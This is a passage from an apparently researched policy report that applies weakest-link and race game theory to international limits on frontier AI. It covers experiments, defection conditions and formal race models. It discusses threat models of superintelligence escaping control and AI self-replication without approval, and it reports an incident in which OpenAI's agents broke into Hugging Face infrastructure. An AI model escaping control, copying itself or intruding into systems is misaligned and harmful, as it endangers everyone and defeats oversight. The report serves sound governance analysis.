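Only about ten groups played each version of the game, and the summation results conflict with a very similar earlier experiment by Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg. In that experiment, uncertainty cut the success rate under summation from 80 to 7 per cent. Its players contributed only about half of what they had pledged, which may explain the difference. The weakest-link result is easier to believe because, under the rule itself, a few low contributors are enough to make a group fail.

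A clear number in a frontier AI limit, such as 10²⁶ operations of training compute, may not help states as much as the known threshold helped these students. The students' threshold was the actual point at which they escaped the loss. States that agreed on 10²⁶ would at least know what the others expected of them, but they could still disagree about whether the danger starts well below or well above that figure. A state that thought the limit too cautious would be less inclined to keep to it.

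### What restores coordination

Researchers have found several ways to keep a group's effort from falling. Caparrós, Blanco and Finus (2025), in *Institution formation in weakest-link games*, let players form a team before they chose their efforts. Those who wanted to join had to confirm their membership, and a single refusal dissolved the team. If the team formed, each member proposed an effort level, and the lowest proposal automatically applied to every member. Players outside the team chose their own efforts.

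When all the players belong to the team, a member can propose 7 without risking a payoff of 10. If somebody else proposes 1, the whole team plays 1 and everyone gets 70, the same as for playing safe. Players always tried to form teams, and they confirmed them in 90 per cent of cases. The lowest effort in a group was then typically between 4 and 7, far above the usual collapse but short of the best outcome. Similarly, the quantal response model predicts that players with fairly modest powers of calculation settle on 1 without teams, but that sufficiently careful players join a team and choose 7 when teams are available.

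Requiring unanimity helped in this game because no member could end up making an effort alone, though people often blame it for weak international agreements. An agreement to limit AI could include a similar rule that releases all members as soon as one exceeds the limit, but this would protect them only if they found out in time.

Riedl and colleagues let players exclude one another. In each round, players chose an effort level and whom they wanted to interact with, and two players interacted only if both agreed. A player's payoff depended on the lowest effort among their partners and grew with the number of partners. In nine out of ten groups of eight, the lowest effort reached 7 within ten rounds. Effort averaged 6.85 over the whole experiment, compared with 4.00 in groups where players could not choose partners, and exclusion also worked in groups of 24.

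When a player had made less effort than a partner and was also the lowest in that partner's circle, the partner cut the link in 38.5 per cent of cases, compared with 0.6 per cent for players who had made at least as much effort. Most of the excluded low contributors soon raised their effort and the others let them back in, so that by the end nearly everyone was interacting with everyone else. About half of the decisions to exclude someone cost the excluder money in the short run. Riedl and colleagues had used as a benchmark a theoretical model of short-sighted players, which predicted that even groups with a free choice of partners would sink to an effort level of 1.

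It is doubtful how far this remedy would carry over to AI. In the experiment, exclusion cost the low contributor money and protected the excluder from the effects of that player's low effort. Other countries could cut a reckless AI developer off from chips or trade, but if its systems endangered the whole world, this would not make anyone else safer. The published version, *Efficient coordination in weakest link games* (2016), adds that letting players choose partners improves results even when exclusion does not materially harm the excluded player. This suggests the protection, or perhaps the embarrassment of being left out, matters a good deal. If the improvement comes mainly from protection, sanctions on a permissive jurisdiction would achieve less than these results suggest.

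Bonuses have had more modest success. Jordi Brandts and David Cooper let groups of four fall into low effort and then raised the reward for coordinating. Effort rose, and it mostly stayed up after they reduced the reward again. Riedl and colleagues note that groups of four in such experiments do better but don't become fully efficient. The large groups in Texas had also, in effect, received a temporary bonus when effort became free for a few rounds, but their effort collapsed as soon as it ended. Higher effort seems more likely to last after a bonus ends in groups of four than in groups of fifteen.

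Roberto Weber had groups start small and grow slowly, with new members who knew how existing members had behaved. According to Riedl and colleagues' summary, groups of up to nine reliably stayed above the minimum, though they were rarely fully efficient, and about a third of the groups that grew to twelve occasionally reached the best outcome. This mildly supports starting an AI limit with a few states and admitting others later. But a state that has not yet joined can still build dangerous systems, whereas Weber's future members could not affect the game until they joined.

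The players' relationships with each other also make a difference. Gächter, Starmer and Tufano (2022), in *Measuring “Group Cohesion” to Reveal the Power of Social Relationships*, found that close-knit groups were very likely to reach the better equilibria, but the US and Chinese governments are far from close-knit.

### From students to states

In some respects, coordination is harder in the experiments than in real diplomacy. In the basic game, the players were strangers who could not speak to each other, and most of them learned only the lowest effort anyone had chosen. Governments can negotiate for years and watch each other. The stakes in the experiments were also small. A typical two-hour session in Texas paid between $5.74 and $35.30, so a player who wrongly trusted the others lost little money. Governments might think harder before choosing, although a government that restrained itself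 alone would also have more to lose.

In other respects the experiments made coordination easier. The players in nearly all of them had identical payoffs, so no one had a lower stand-alone level than the rest and thus a reason to veto a higher one. Caparrós and Finus write that experiments are still needed with players who differ, and with payments between them. States that disagree about the danger would face a conflict over the level as well as the problem of trust.

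Players also could not profit from getting ahead of the others. A player who dropped from 7 to 1 while everyone else stayed at 7 gave up 60 points. In a race where a lone defector wins a prize, low effort would be tempting as well as safe, and groups would presumably find it harder to cooperate. The teams would then struggle too if their members could back out of agreements, as a state that signs an AI treaty can. In the experiment, the rules carried out agreements automatically.

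## Which parts of AI safety depend on the least careful actor

In the laboratory games, the experimenters chose the aggregation rule and told the players what it was. With AI, the rule depends on how a particular harm comes about. A hiring program that discriminates against applicants in Brazil does its damage there, whatever Canada allows, while an engineered virus released in Brazil could reach Canada within days. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) is therefore too general when it gives, as one reason for treaties, that no jurisdiction can contain the harms of AI within its borders.

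*Collective Action on Artificial Intelligence* (de Neufville, 2021) summarises a review that de Neufville wrote with Seth Baum, an early attempt to apply collective action theory to AI. It singles out whether the outcome depends mainly on one actor's effort or needs contributions from many as one of the features that make collective action problems easy or hard. The review's main distinction, however, is between situations where individual and collective interests diverge, as in a dangerous race, and situations where they converge, as in agreeing on a common platform. This distinction concerns actors' motives and doesn't settle how their contributions combine.

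In *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues from Oxford, the Carnegie Endowment, Tsinghua University and elsewhere matched parts of AI safety with three aggregation rules. They think shared standards for assessing safety need the combined effort of many countries, as phasing out ozone-destroying chemicals did. Basic safety capabilities and monitoring follow the weakest-link rule, because unsafe development anywhere could endanger everyone. Breakthroughs in formal verification (proving mathematically that a program does what it should) follow the best-shot rule, because one discovery can serve the whole world.

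They give each rule only a short paragraph, and one of their classifications is doubtful. They worry that developers will move to places with laxer rules, and they treat this as a problem of combined effort. But if dangerous work can move freely to the laxest jurisdiction, that jurisdiction's rules determine how safe everyone is, which would make common standards a weakest-link good too.

The table sorts five tasks by the rule that seems to fit each best (own classification).

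| Task | Aggregation rule | What one careless actor can do |
|---|---|---|
| Restraint on dangerous development | Weakest-link, among those able to build the system | Create the danger that the others avoided |
| Security of model weights | Weakest-link, among holders of similar models | Let a thief copy what the others guard |
| Safety research | Best-shot for discoveries, weakest-link for their use | Ignore a method that everyone else has adopted |
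| Defences against misuse | Best-shot for inventing them, weaker-link for installing them | Leave a gap, which matters most for harms that spread |
| Building a first safe advanced system | Best-shot if an attempt succeeds, weakest-link if a failed attempt is catastrophic | Cause a disaster before anyone succeeds |

### Restraint and stolen models

Restraint follows the weakest-link rule when the most dangerous system anywhere sets the danger for everyone. In the example of three states with capabilities of 2, 2 and 9, the most capable system was also the most dangerous, but it need not be, because its developer may also have the best safeguards. Suppose three developers have systems with capabilities of 9, 6 and 3, and safeguards adequate up to levels of 9, 3 and 2 (own illustration). If danger is capability minus safeguard level, the three values are 0, 3 and 1, so the middle developer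 sets the danger for everyone. The leader would not reduce that danger by slowing down, but it could cut it from 3 to 1 by sharing its safeguards with the middle developer.

An actor is a weak link only if it can build a dangerous system. A country with no AI laws and no large data centres is not yet one, though it could become one. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) predicts that better algorithms and chips will let developers with less and less computing power reach each capability. *Towards Responsible Governing AI Proliferation* (2024) quotes Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, who thought that nobody could control a technology that becomes more than a hundred times cheaper in half a decade. If the cost fell exactly a hundredfold in that time, it would halve about every nine months, and a developer with a tenth of the leader's budget could build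 the same system two and a half years after the leader (own calculation).

A model's weights are the numbers set during its training, and anyone who copies them has the model. A thief needs only one copy, so security depends on the worst-guarded holder, as with the two countries guarding weapons in Barbieri and Malueg's example. Publishing the weights has much the same effect as a theft. Here too the comparison is among holders of similar models, since stealing a small company's weak chatbot gives a thief none of the leaders' capabilities.

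Even when all holders of model weights are equally careful, the risk that one loses them grows with the number of holders, and nobody can reliably recall a file once it has spread. As a hypothetical example, if each holder has an independent 5 per cent chance of losing its weights in a given year, the chance that at least one does is about 23 per cent with five holders and 40 per cent with ten.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) compares the problem with keeping fissile material from terrorists, and proposes guarding AI chips and research ideas as well as weights. The nuclear record is somewhat encouraging. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* notes that there has been no nuclear terrorism in nearly eighty years, although North Korea expanded its nuclear capacity partly through illegal networks. But model weights are much easier to copy than uranium. Rivals do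 share an interest in this kind of security. According to GCSP, Bessent said in May 2026 that Washington and Beijing would set up a protocol to keep the most advanced models away from terrorists and other rogue actors.

### Research, defences and the first safe system

The least careful actor matters least in safety research. If one laboratory finds a reliable way to tell whether a model is deceiving its users, others don't need to rediscover it. This is an argument for concentrating resources. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) describes a possible joint project with its own computing power and access to leading developers' models, modelled on CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, and ITER, the international fusion experiment.

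But a discovery protects people only if developers use it, so the least careful actor matters again at that stage. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, note that in the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for devices that prevent an unauthorised nuclear detonation. Installing these devices on American warheads could not prevent an accident with a Soviet one, so the United States benefited from sharing the designs. Bucknall and colleagues think that a state with a reliable way to stop an AI system from copying and improving itself without approval could share it for the same reason, if doing so revealed nothing sensitive.

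Some safety techniques also make AI systems more useful and more powerful. One is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgments of its answers. A leader that shares such a technique may strengthen the rival it was trying to make safer. Blomquist and colleagues call this the "safety-capability paradox". They think incident procedures, testing protocols and shutdown mechanisms are easier to separate from capabilities than alignment research, which aims to get a system to pursue the goals its makers intend. Bucknall and colleagues consider verification methods and shared protocols particularly suitable for cooperation between rivals. Some cooperation on safety research already exists. By Bucknall and colleagues' count, China overtook Britain in 2017 as the most frequent foreign partner of American AI safety researchers, though most American work in the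 field has no foreign co-authors.

Defences against misuse also have to be invented and then used. One company can find a flaw in widely used software and write a patch for everyone, but each hospital has to install it. A hospital that fails to install it mainly endangers itself and its patients. Engineered viruses are worse, because an outbreak in the least prepared country can spread to all the others.

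The forum post *AI offense-defense balance in a multipolar world* describes the attacker's usual advantage as a "many-to-one" problem, in which the defender has to close many gaps and the attacker needs only one. Another post, *The dual-use gap*, argues that defensive AI may not reach everyone who needs it in time. Inventing a good defence is therefore not enough, and the country that invents it may have to pay for others to use it.

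Building the first safe advanced system is the hardest task to classify. BlueDot Impact's *Global vulnerability* suggests that the risk from unsafe AI may fall sharply soon after somebody learns to build powerful AI safely. Others would have less reason to deploy unsafe systems, and the safe ones could help society withstand the remaining threats, so one success might be enough for everyone.

But attempts to build a safe superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than people at nearly all mental tasks, may themselves be dangerous. When ten laboratories try to develop a vaccine and nine fail, the failures cost money, but a failed attempt at a safe superintelligence could be the catastrophe the project was meant to prevent. Too many attempts may therefore be a more serious problem here than the usual best-shot problem of everyone waiting for someone else to act.

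### What a second defector adds

If one state has already broken a limit on frontier AI, restraint by the others still makes people safer when each defector would create a separate hazard. When the hazard is common to all of them, the most advanced or least careful actor determines the level of danger, so a second defector adds nothing to it.

In this report's own illustration, each defector alone creates a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe. If the defectors create separate hazards, their risks are independent, so the chance of at least one catastrophe from n defectors is 1 − 0.9ⁿ.

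| Number of defectors | Common hazard | Separate hazards |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 10% | 19% |
| 5 | 10% | 41% |
| 10 | 10% | 65% |

The first defection adds the same risk in both columns. After that, holding back makes no one safer if the hazard is common, but if the hazards are separate, a state that declines to become the second defector keeps the risk at 10 per cent instead of 19.

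Developers can share a single hazard because the first superintelligence determines everyone's future, so later ones make no difference. They can also share one because they all rely on the same method. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that the method is unsound, and that any system built with it would then cause a catastrophe. The risk from that flaw is 10 per cent whether one developer uses the method or ten do.

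In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic, imagines that a country would create a 50 per cent risk of human extinction by building superintelligence, while its rival would create a 60 per cent risk. If neither rushes, the eventual risk is 10 per cent.

If the rival rushes anyway and only the first system counts, a country that is certain to win lowers the risk from 60 to 50 per cent by rushing too. If both countries' systems count and their failures are independent, rushing too raises the risk from 60 to 80 per cent (own calculation), because humanity survives only if both systems are safe, and the chance of that is 0.5 × 0.4. So a government that believes it is the more careful developer has a safety argument for racing in the first case and against it in the second. Carlsmith notes that if each country's rush adds enough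 risk of its own, mutual restraint can be the only rational equilibrium.

AI probably poses both sorts of hazard. Losing control of a superintelligence looks mostly like a common hazard, especially if developers share their methods. Misuse is closer to separate hazards, because each additional badly guarded model may give more people the means to do harm. BlueDot Impact also describes a danger that is neither sort, in which many businesses, though only a small share of the total, deploy moderately capable systems with the wrong goals and together cause humanity to lose control permanently. This catastrophe requires some minimum number of such businesses, so one defector would not be enough.

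### If one builder is enough

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares take the purest weakest-link view. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that a superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone, including its builders. Yudkowsky had earlier written in *Pausing AI Developments Isn’t Enough* that "we all live or die as one". On this view, restraint by other countries protects no one if a single country goes ahead.

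Yudkowsky and Soares are nevertheless fairly hopeful about treaties in *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, on the book's website. They argue that a government that understood the danger would have no reason to rush ahead. Even North Korea, which built nuclear weapons in defiance of international law, has not used them, because its leaders know that nobody would win. People who expect a country to defect are, in their view, imagining leaders who see a 95 per cent chance of great wealth and power and a 5 per cent chance that everyone dies. Yudkowsky and Soares think those odds are badly wrong, but they concede that some leaders might believe them, so they want monitoring and enforcement.

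In the weakest-link game, identical players could agree on the best level because none wanted less than the others. Yudkowsky and Soares expect states to become more like such players once they understand the facts. A government that believes in the 95 per cent would have a much lower stand-alone level, and without outside pressure it would set the level for everyone. Carlsmith takes this possibility seriously. A government that did not believe in the danger might rush whatever the others did, and might not even want an agreement for everyone to slow down. Better evidence about the danger could therefore encourage restraint more than better evidence about rivals' actions.

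The claim that one builder is enough rests on strong assumptions. In its review, the online publication Lawfare names three questions that the book does not settle: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned system would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before anyone builds a superhuman system. If alignment is fairly easy, even a reckless builder may avoid disaster by luck. If other AI systems of similar strength already exist, they might restrain one that escapes. Yudkowsky and Soares have to assume that no defence will be ready in time, however long the first builder's rivals have had to prepare.

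Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, also regard loss of control as a threat to everyone's survival. They report that the political scientist James Fearon is more confident about defence, arguing that countermeasures could protect a country's nuclear deterrent even from a superintelligent attacker. Such countermeasures might stop one state from disarming another, but hidden nuclear-armed submarines would be little help against an AI system that had already escaped its makers' control.

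In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for users around the world, and compromised part of its infrastructure. OpenAI reported the break-in to European regulators, according to LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky*. The incident shows that one developer's failure can harm outsiders. It does not show that one failure can cause a global catastrophe, or that defences would fail against a much more capable system.

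### If the careful are also the strongest

Some hope instead that the most careful developers will stay ahead and use their AI to protect everyone else. *AI offense-defense balance in a multipolar world* considers whether defensive AI could protect the world well enough to make it less dependent on pauses. If it could, safety would be much closer to a best-shot good, where the strongest careful actor sets the level of safety for everyone. A permissive jurisdiction could then do only limited damage.

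Whether a careful developer's AI can protect everyone from an unsafe one depends on how large an advantage the defender needs. Suppose, using made-up numbers, that the best careful developer's system has a capability of 9 and the best unsafe system has a capability of 6. If the defender only has to match the attacker, everyone is safe. If attacking is so much easier that the defender needs twice the attacker's capability, the careful developer's system would need a capability of 12, and the unsafe system gets through. *AI offense-defense balance in a multipolar world* concludes that the balance is still uncertain, so humanity might remain in danger even after someone solves alignment.

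Carlsmith sees great promise in having AI systems do alignment research, because human researchers are few and slow. He also thinks AI could create new options for restraint. But he does not think AI researchers would remove the need for restraint, since the research would still take time even if AI systems did most of it. A leading developer can get some of that time by "burning a lead", which means using its head start to slow down and work on safety without falling behind.

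A developer that plans to protect the world with its AI must use its lead both to make the system safe and to build defences with it. Suppose the developer is twelve months ahead of a careless rival and spends eight months on safety (own illustration). It then has four months to build the defences and distribute them worldwide. If this takes ten months, everyone is exposed to the rival's system for six. The developer would have more time if the rival held back, so even people who rely on defence have a reason to want a limit that others keep.

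Some earlier leads were short. BlueDot Impact recounts that about a year after OpenAI announced GPT-3, a language model of unprecedented size, researchers at the Chinese company Huawei released one of comparable size. By roughly six months later, about six developers in all had similarly large models, including some in South Korea and Israel. Google released a model comparable to OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2 within two months.

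These examples date from 2020 to 2022, and a language model's size is an imperfect measure of its ability. BlueDot Impact mentions that some researchers thought the large Chinese models of the time performed much worse. Building a frontier system has also become far more expensive since then, which could slow imitators down. But theft or publication of the weights could cut the delay to almost nothing. Still, this record gives little support to a plan that needs several years between the first dangerous system and the next.

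### If society can absorb the harm

Some people doubt that restraint or a technical lead will last, and would rather prepare society for the spread of dangerous capabilities. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who regard AI as a normal technology like electricity, are among the best-known advocates of putting resilience first. They argue that attempts to keep powerful AI in a few hands are hard to enforce and leave society more fragile if they fail.

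*Towards Responsible Governing AI Proliferation* also argues that the ways AI spreads are less visible to regulators, and harder to police, than a few giant training projects. It therefore calls the atomic bomb a poor comparison, since building a bomb took a vast, centralised national project, and a country either had one or did not. The paper warns that societies without enough safeguards or resilience might rush into proliferation "at their peril".

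Resilience resembles the house on stilts in Brooks's objection to the sea wall. A country with good disease surveillance, secure software and spare hospital capacity has some protection even if its neighbours are careless. One defector can still hurt it, but the amount of harm also depends on the country's own preparation. Preparation takes time, and *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* suggests limiting computing power to gain that time before advanced capabilities spread widely. A temporary limit with some leaks could then be worthwhile if societies used the delay to prepare.

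Other industries offer some support for this approach. Blomquist and colleagues describe how nuclear, aviation and food safety often began with local or national rules, and how accidents and contamination led to improvements that later contributed to international standards. The Three Mile Island nuclear accident, for example, made practice safer in the United States before it influenced other countries. Even a local AI accident may do wider harm. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) warns that a few prominent incidents anywhere can create enough unease to keep everyone from benefiting from a technology. A careful developer may therefore lose customers, or permission to operate, because of a careless one in another country.

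Learning from accidents works only if the first ones are survivable. That is a reasonable assumption for most fraud and many cyberattacks, but a much riskier one for an engineered pandemic. If a superintelligence escaped control and could not be stopped, there would be no chance to write better rules afterward.

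## When breaking a limit pays, and when one breach ends restraint

The sea-wall game leaves out the prize that a state may win by going past a frontier AI limit while its rivals stay within it. This prize may lead a state to break the limit even though it fears the disaster the limit guards against. Whether other states then follow depends on how the dangers combine.

### The prize and the added danger

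Suppose that a state is deciding whether to keep to a limit. Let r be the chance of disaster if it does, and p the amount by which its own breach would raise that chance. A disaster would cost this state L, and breaking the limit would bring it a private gain g. Its expected payoff is −rL if it keeps to the limit and g − (r + p)L if it breaks it. The term rL appears in both, so breaking the limit pays when

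g > p·L

The danger that exists anyway, r, no longer appears. A government can therefore think AI is extremely dangerous and still break the limit, if it believes most of the danger will come whatever it does.

L is the loss to that one state, not to the world. If ten states would each lose 100 in a disaster, a breach that adds 5 percentage points of risk creates an expected loss of 5 for the breaker and 50 for the ten states together (own illustration). If the breaker gains between 5 and 50, it benefits from the breach but the group is worse off. A state that cared about the other nine as much as about itself would hold back throughout that range.

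Governments act on their estimates of g, p and L. Nobody has measured p for frontier AI, and well-informed people disagree enormously about it, so two states with the same interests can easily disagree about whether the condition holds.

### One optimist among ten states

Suppose ten states have agreed on a limit. Each would gain 2 by breaking it and lose 100 in a disaster, and each believes a breach would raise the risk of disaster by 5 percentage points. The expected loss from a breach is 5, which is more than the gain of 2, so all ten keep to the limit.

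Then one government becomes convinced that the added risk is only 1 per cent. It now expects to gain 2 and lose 1, so it breaks the limit. If the true figure is 5 per cent, that government is 3 worse off on balance and each of the other nine is 5 worse off.

What the nine do next depends on whether the hazard is common to all of them. If it is, a second state that goes no further than the first adds nothing to it, so p falls from 5 per cent to zero for each of the nine. Breaking the limit still brings a state 2 and no longer adds to its expected loss, so all nine break it, even though their beliefs are the same as when they were holding back. Every state ends up with 2 − 5, or −3, where it used to have 0.

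With separate hazards, a second breach adds a 5 per cent risk of its own, which matters only in the 95 per cent of cases where the first breach does not cause a disaster. The expected loss from the second breach is therefore 4.75. The table shows what the next state to break the limit would lose by doing so.

| States that have already broken the limit | Added loss, common hazard | Added loss, separate hazards |
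|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 1 | 0 | 4.75 |
| 5 | 0 | 3.87 |
| 9 | 0 | 3.15 |

The gain of 2 is smaller than every figure in the last column. Under separate hazards, the other nine therefore hold back after the optimist's breach, even though that breach has put everyone in danger. The last of them would hold back even if all the others had broken the limit.

Real hazards are probably a mixture of separate and common danger. In this example, the others would still keep to the limit after one breach as long as slightly more than 2 of the 5 percentage points were separate. So the others could stay restrained after one defection even if more than half of the danger were common.

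With a common hazard, states can also abandon a limit merely because they expect another state to break it. A state that sees a 60 per cent chance of a breach by someone else expects its own breach to add danger only in the remaining 40 per cent of cases. Its expected loss is then 40 per cent of 5, which is 2, the same as its gain. If nine other states decide independently, each needs only about a 10 per cent chance of breaking the limit to produce that 60 per cent chance. Once all ten have broken the limit, they can restore safety only by returning to it together, because a state that returns alone gives up 2 and removes no danger.

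Although the others' readiness to follow helps a breach spread, it can also prevent one if the gain comes from being ahead, because followers take most of that gain away. Suppose the optimist's gain would drop from 2 to 0.5 as soon as the others caught up, while it expects to lose 1 from the added danger. If it thinks they would follow quickly, it does better to keep to the limit.

### The free driver

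The economist Martin Weitzman described a related problem in climate policy, the "free driver". A free driver does more of something than others want, unlike a free rider, who does too little. Spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere would cool the planet, perhaps so cheaply that a single country could do it alone. If three countries wanted cooling of 0.2, 0.5 and 1.5 degrees, all three would get 1.5 (own illustration).

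Frontier AI resembles this case because the developer most eager to proceed can set the level of danger for everyone, which is the weakest-link rule for restraint seen from the developer's side. But Weitzman's other countries have no reason to join in. A country that wanted half a degree of cooling and got one and a half won't send up its own aircraft, so a free driver in geoengineering would probably act alone. With AI, the states that hold back bear the danger and also miss the rewards, so they may well join the defector, perhaps soon.

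States may also go too far for different reasons. A hot country and a cold one can agree on all the facts about the climate and still want different temperatures. The optimist among the ten states wanted the same things as the others but went ahead because its estimate of p was lower. Better evidence might change the optimist's decision, but it would not make a hot country want less cooling. When states' estimates of a danger scatter around the truth, the most optimistic state is likely to act first and to be wrong, a problem philosophers call the unilateralist's curse.

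### Choosing how careful to be

The ten states could only keep to the limit or break it. In the first formal model of an AI race, *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), all n teams race to build the first powerful AI, and each chooses how much care to take. The report became a journal article in 2016, and much of the later work builds on it.

Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team's score is its capability minus its safety level, because precautions slow it down. The team with the highest score wins, and its AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 after a disaster and 1 − e if a rival's AI succeeds, where e measures the enmity between teams. At e = 0 a team doesn't care whose AI succeeds, and at e = 1 a rival's success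 is as bad for it as a disaster.

If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, the solution is short. A team that cuts its safety level by a small amount raises its chance of winning by that amount divided by µ, and each extra win is worth s × e to it. The cut also makes disaster more likely in the one case out of n in which the team would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance at

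s = µ/(e·n)

or at complete safety if this comes to more than 1. Enmity and extra teams both lower s. A high µ raises it, because skimping on safety gains a team little when capability mostly decides the race.

Armstrong and colleagues solve two further cases, one where each team knows only its own capability and one where all capabilities are public. The table gives the probability of disaster, calculated for this report from their formulas with µ = 2.

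| What the teams know | 2 teams, e = 1 | 5 teams, e = 1 | 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 5 teams, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 60% | 0% | 20% |
| Own capability | 33% | 67% | 19% | 44% |
| All capabilities | 42% | 67% | 23% | 45% |

These percentages depend on an arbitrary scale and don't predict anything about real AI, so the comparisons between them are more useful than the values. Going from two teams to five makes disaster more likely in every row here. But the risk can fall when teams know only their own capability and µ is high. With µ = 4 and e = 0.5, it falls from 4.7 per cent with two teams to 4.0 per cent with five, because only teams with low capability take risks there, and a weak team rarely wins against four others.

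In every column, the race is safest when teams lack information about capabilities. When all capabilities are public, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by e, so a leader with a narrow lead takes almost no precautions. A team that doesn't know how close the race is can't cut its precautions in response. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that information about progress can be a hazard, but that secrecy also makes it harder to build the trust an agreement needs.

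They assume that nobody can decline to race and that a disaster is never worse than the success of the most hated rival. Both assumptions make racing look attractive. A government that expected a disaster to kill everyone would presumably much rather lose the race.

In a 2024 article on international technology races, Nicholas Emery-Xu, Andrew Park and Robert Trager studied how uncertainty about rivals' differing capabilities affects how much states invest in safety. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) presents a model in which the temptation to cut corners is greatest when rivals are almost level, and a smaller prize for winning makes restraint easier to sustain. It cites the 2024 article and the 2013 model in support of both results.

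### When a rival can respond

In the 2013 model, each team chooses only once, so no team can respond to a rival's carelessness. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two firms can change speed at any moment, which reverses the earlier finding about information.

In their model, the danger depends on how far the more capable firm is ahead of safety research. A firm's profit at each moment is e^(αA − βB), where e is the usual mathematical constant, A is the firm's own capability, B is its rival's, and α is larger than β. A firm that races adds one unit of capability per unit of time. Safety research advances at a speed v between 0 and 1. A firm that paces also advances at v, which keeps it level with safety research.

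If both firms race, their profits grow at the rate α − β. If both pace, profits grow at only v(α − β). Pacing therefore costs them growth of (1 − v)(α − β), and in return they avoid a hazard h, the chance per unit of time of losing all future profits. Joint pacing earns more than joint racing when

h > (1 − v)(α − β)

This is the condition g < p·L applied continuously, where L is everything the firm would ever earn. If the hazard rises during the race, h is the constant hazard that would make racing equally valuable.

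Above a higher cutoff, (1 − v)α, a leader no longer gains by racing, even against a rival that never slows down, because a short period level with the rival, in safety, is worth more than the ground the leader gives up. In one of the paper's examples, α is 2, β is 1 and v is one half, so the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. If only these two patterns of play are compared, the firms race at a hazard of 0.4, both racing and pacing are equilibria at 0.9, and only pacing is an equilibrium at 1.1.

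When the hazard is between the two cutoffs, the threat of a permanent race can keep both firms pacing. Each firm paces as long as both always have, and if either ever races, both race forever. Fudenberg and Koh prove that, when the hazard can never exceed the higher cutoff, permanent pacing is possible exactly when each firm always does at least as well from it as from a permanent race. The ten-state example was somewhat similar, in that the optimist held back because its followers would have taken the prize.

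The firm that is behind has no such reason for restraint. In the pacing equilibrium, it races at full speed until it catches up, because the danger to both firms depends only on the leader. Even after the leader pauses, the danger continues until safety research catches up with its existing systems. If the gap is very large, the leader prefers to keep racing.

Faster safety research makes pacing easier to sustain, mainly because a pacing firm then gives up less growth. But when the hazard rises in proportion to the gap, racing can remain an equilibrium even if safety research moves almost as fast as a racing firm. A safety breakthrough would therefore not by itself move two rivals that distrust each other to the better equilibrium, in which both pace.

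Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that a new model stays hidden inside the company for a fixed time before release. A firm can now race in secret during that time, and because its rival keeps pacing, it builds a lead that it can keep. If the hazard is below the lower cutoff, pacing is impossible even without the delay. If the hazard is high enough, pacing survives any delay, and in between it survives only a short one. With the numbers above, a discount rate of 3 and a constant hazard, firms facing a hazard of 0.9 could tolerate a hidden period about seven times as long as firms facing 0.6 (own calculation). A moderate increase in the perceived danger can therefore offset a good deal of secrecy.

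Information was harmful in the 2013 model because a team that learned the race was close could respond only by cutting corners. Here the same knowledge lets a firm punish a breach, and the expectation of punishment prevents the breach. AI developers watch each other and adjust over years, so this model seems more realistic. Fudenberg and Koh therefore think companies would benefit from committing to reveal internal progress, for instance through the embedded outside evaluators that Amodei proposed.

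### Restraint out of self-interest

Critics of a moratorium on superintelligence usually argue that it might be good for the world but would never be in any single country's interest. Roussel and colleagues test that claim in a model with two states, a frontrunner and a laggard, which each choose once between pausing and racing. Racing makes a state more likely to win but carries a 15 per cent risk that its superintelligence escapes control. That figure is a judgement based on surveys of AI researchers. In one survey of more than 2,700 researchers, between 38 and 51 per cent put the chance of extremely bad outcomes at 10 per cent or more.

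A safe win is worth 1, and losing safely is worth 1 − W, where W is the size of the winner's advantage. Both states lose C if a superintelligence is uncontrolled. Unlike in the 2013 model, C has no upper limit, so a disaster can be much worse than losing the race. The higher the technological uncertainty, σ, the less a head start or a burst of speed determines who wins.

If the other state pauses, a state does best to pause as well when

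(1 − s)(1 + C) > W(1 − P)(1 − e^(−B)), with B = (1 − s)/σ

P is the state's chance of winning if both make the same choice, and s is 0.85, the chance that a racer's system stays under control. This formula rearranges the threshold in the paper's appendix to show that it is the same defection condition as before. The left side is the added danger, 15 per cent, times the fall from a safe win to a disaster. The right side is the gain from racing. Both sides are per race that the racer would win. The table gives the resulting thresholds for two states that are exactly level (own calculation).

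| Winner's advantage and uncertainty | Pausing is best if the rival pauses | Pausing is best even if the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| W = 1, σ = 0.1 | C above 1.6 | C above 8.9 |
| W = 1, σ = 0.2 | C above 0.8 | C above 2.2 |
| W = 0.7, σ = 0.1 | C above 0.8 | C above 5.9 |

In the first row, two states will race if they consider losing control less than 1.6 times as bad as winning is good. Above 8.9 times, both will pause whatever the other does. Roussel and colleagues call the first situation Preemption and the second Safe Harmony. Between the two thresholds, each state wants to pause only if the other does, so the outcome depends on trust. A smaller prize lowers both thresholds. So does greater uncertainty, because a state that cuts corners is then less sure of winning.

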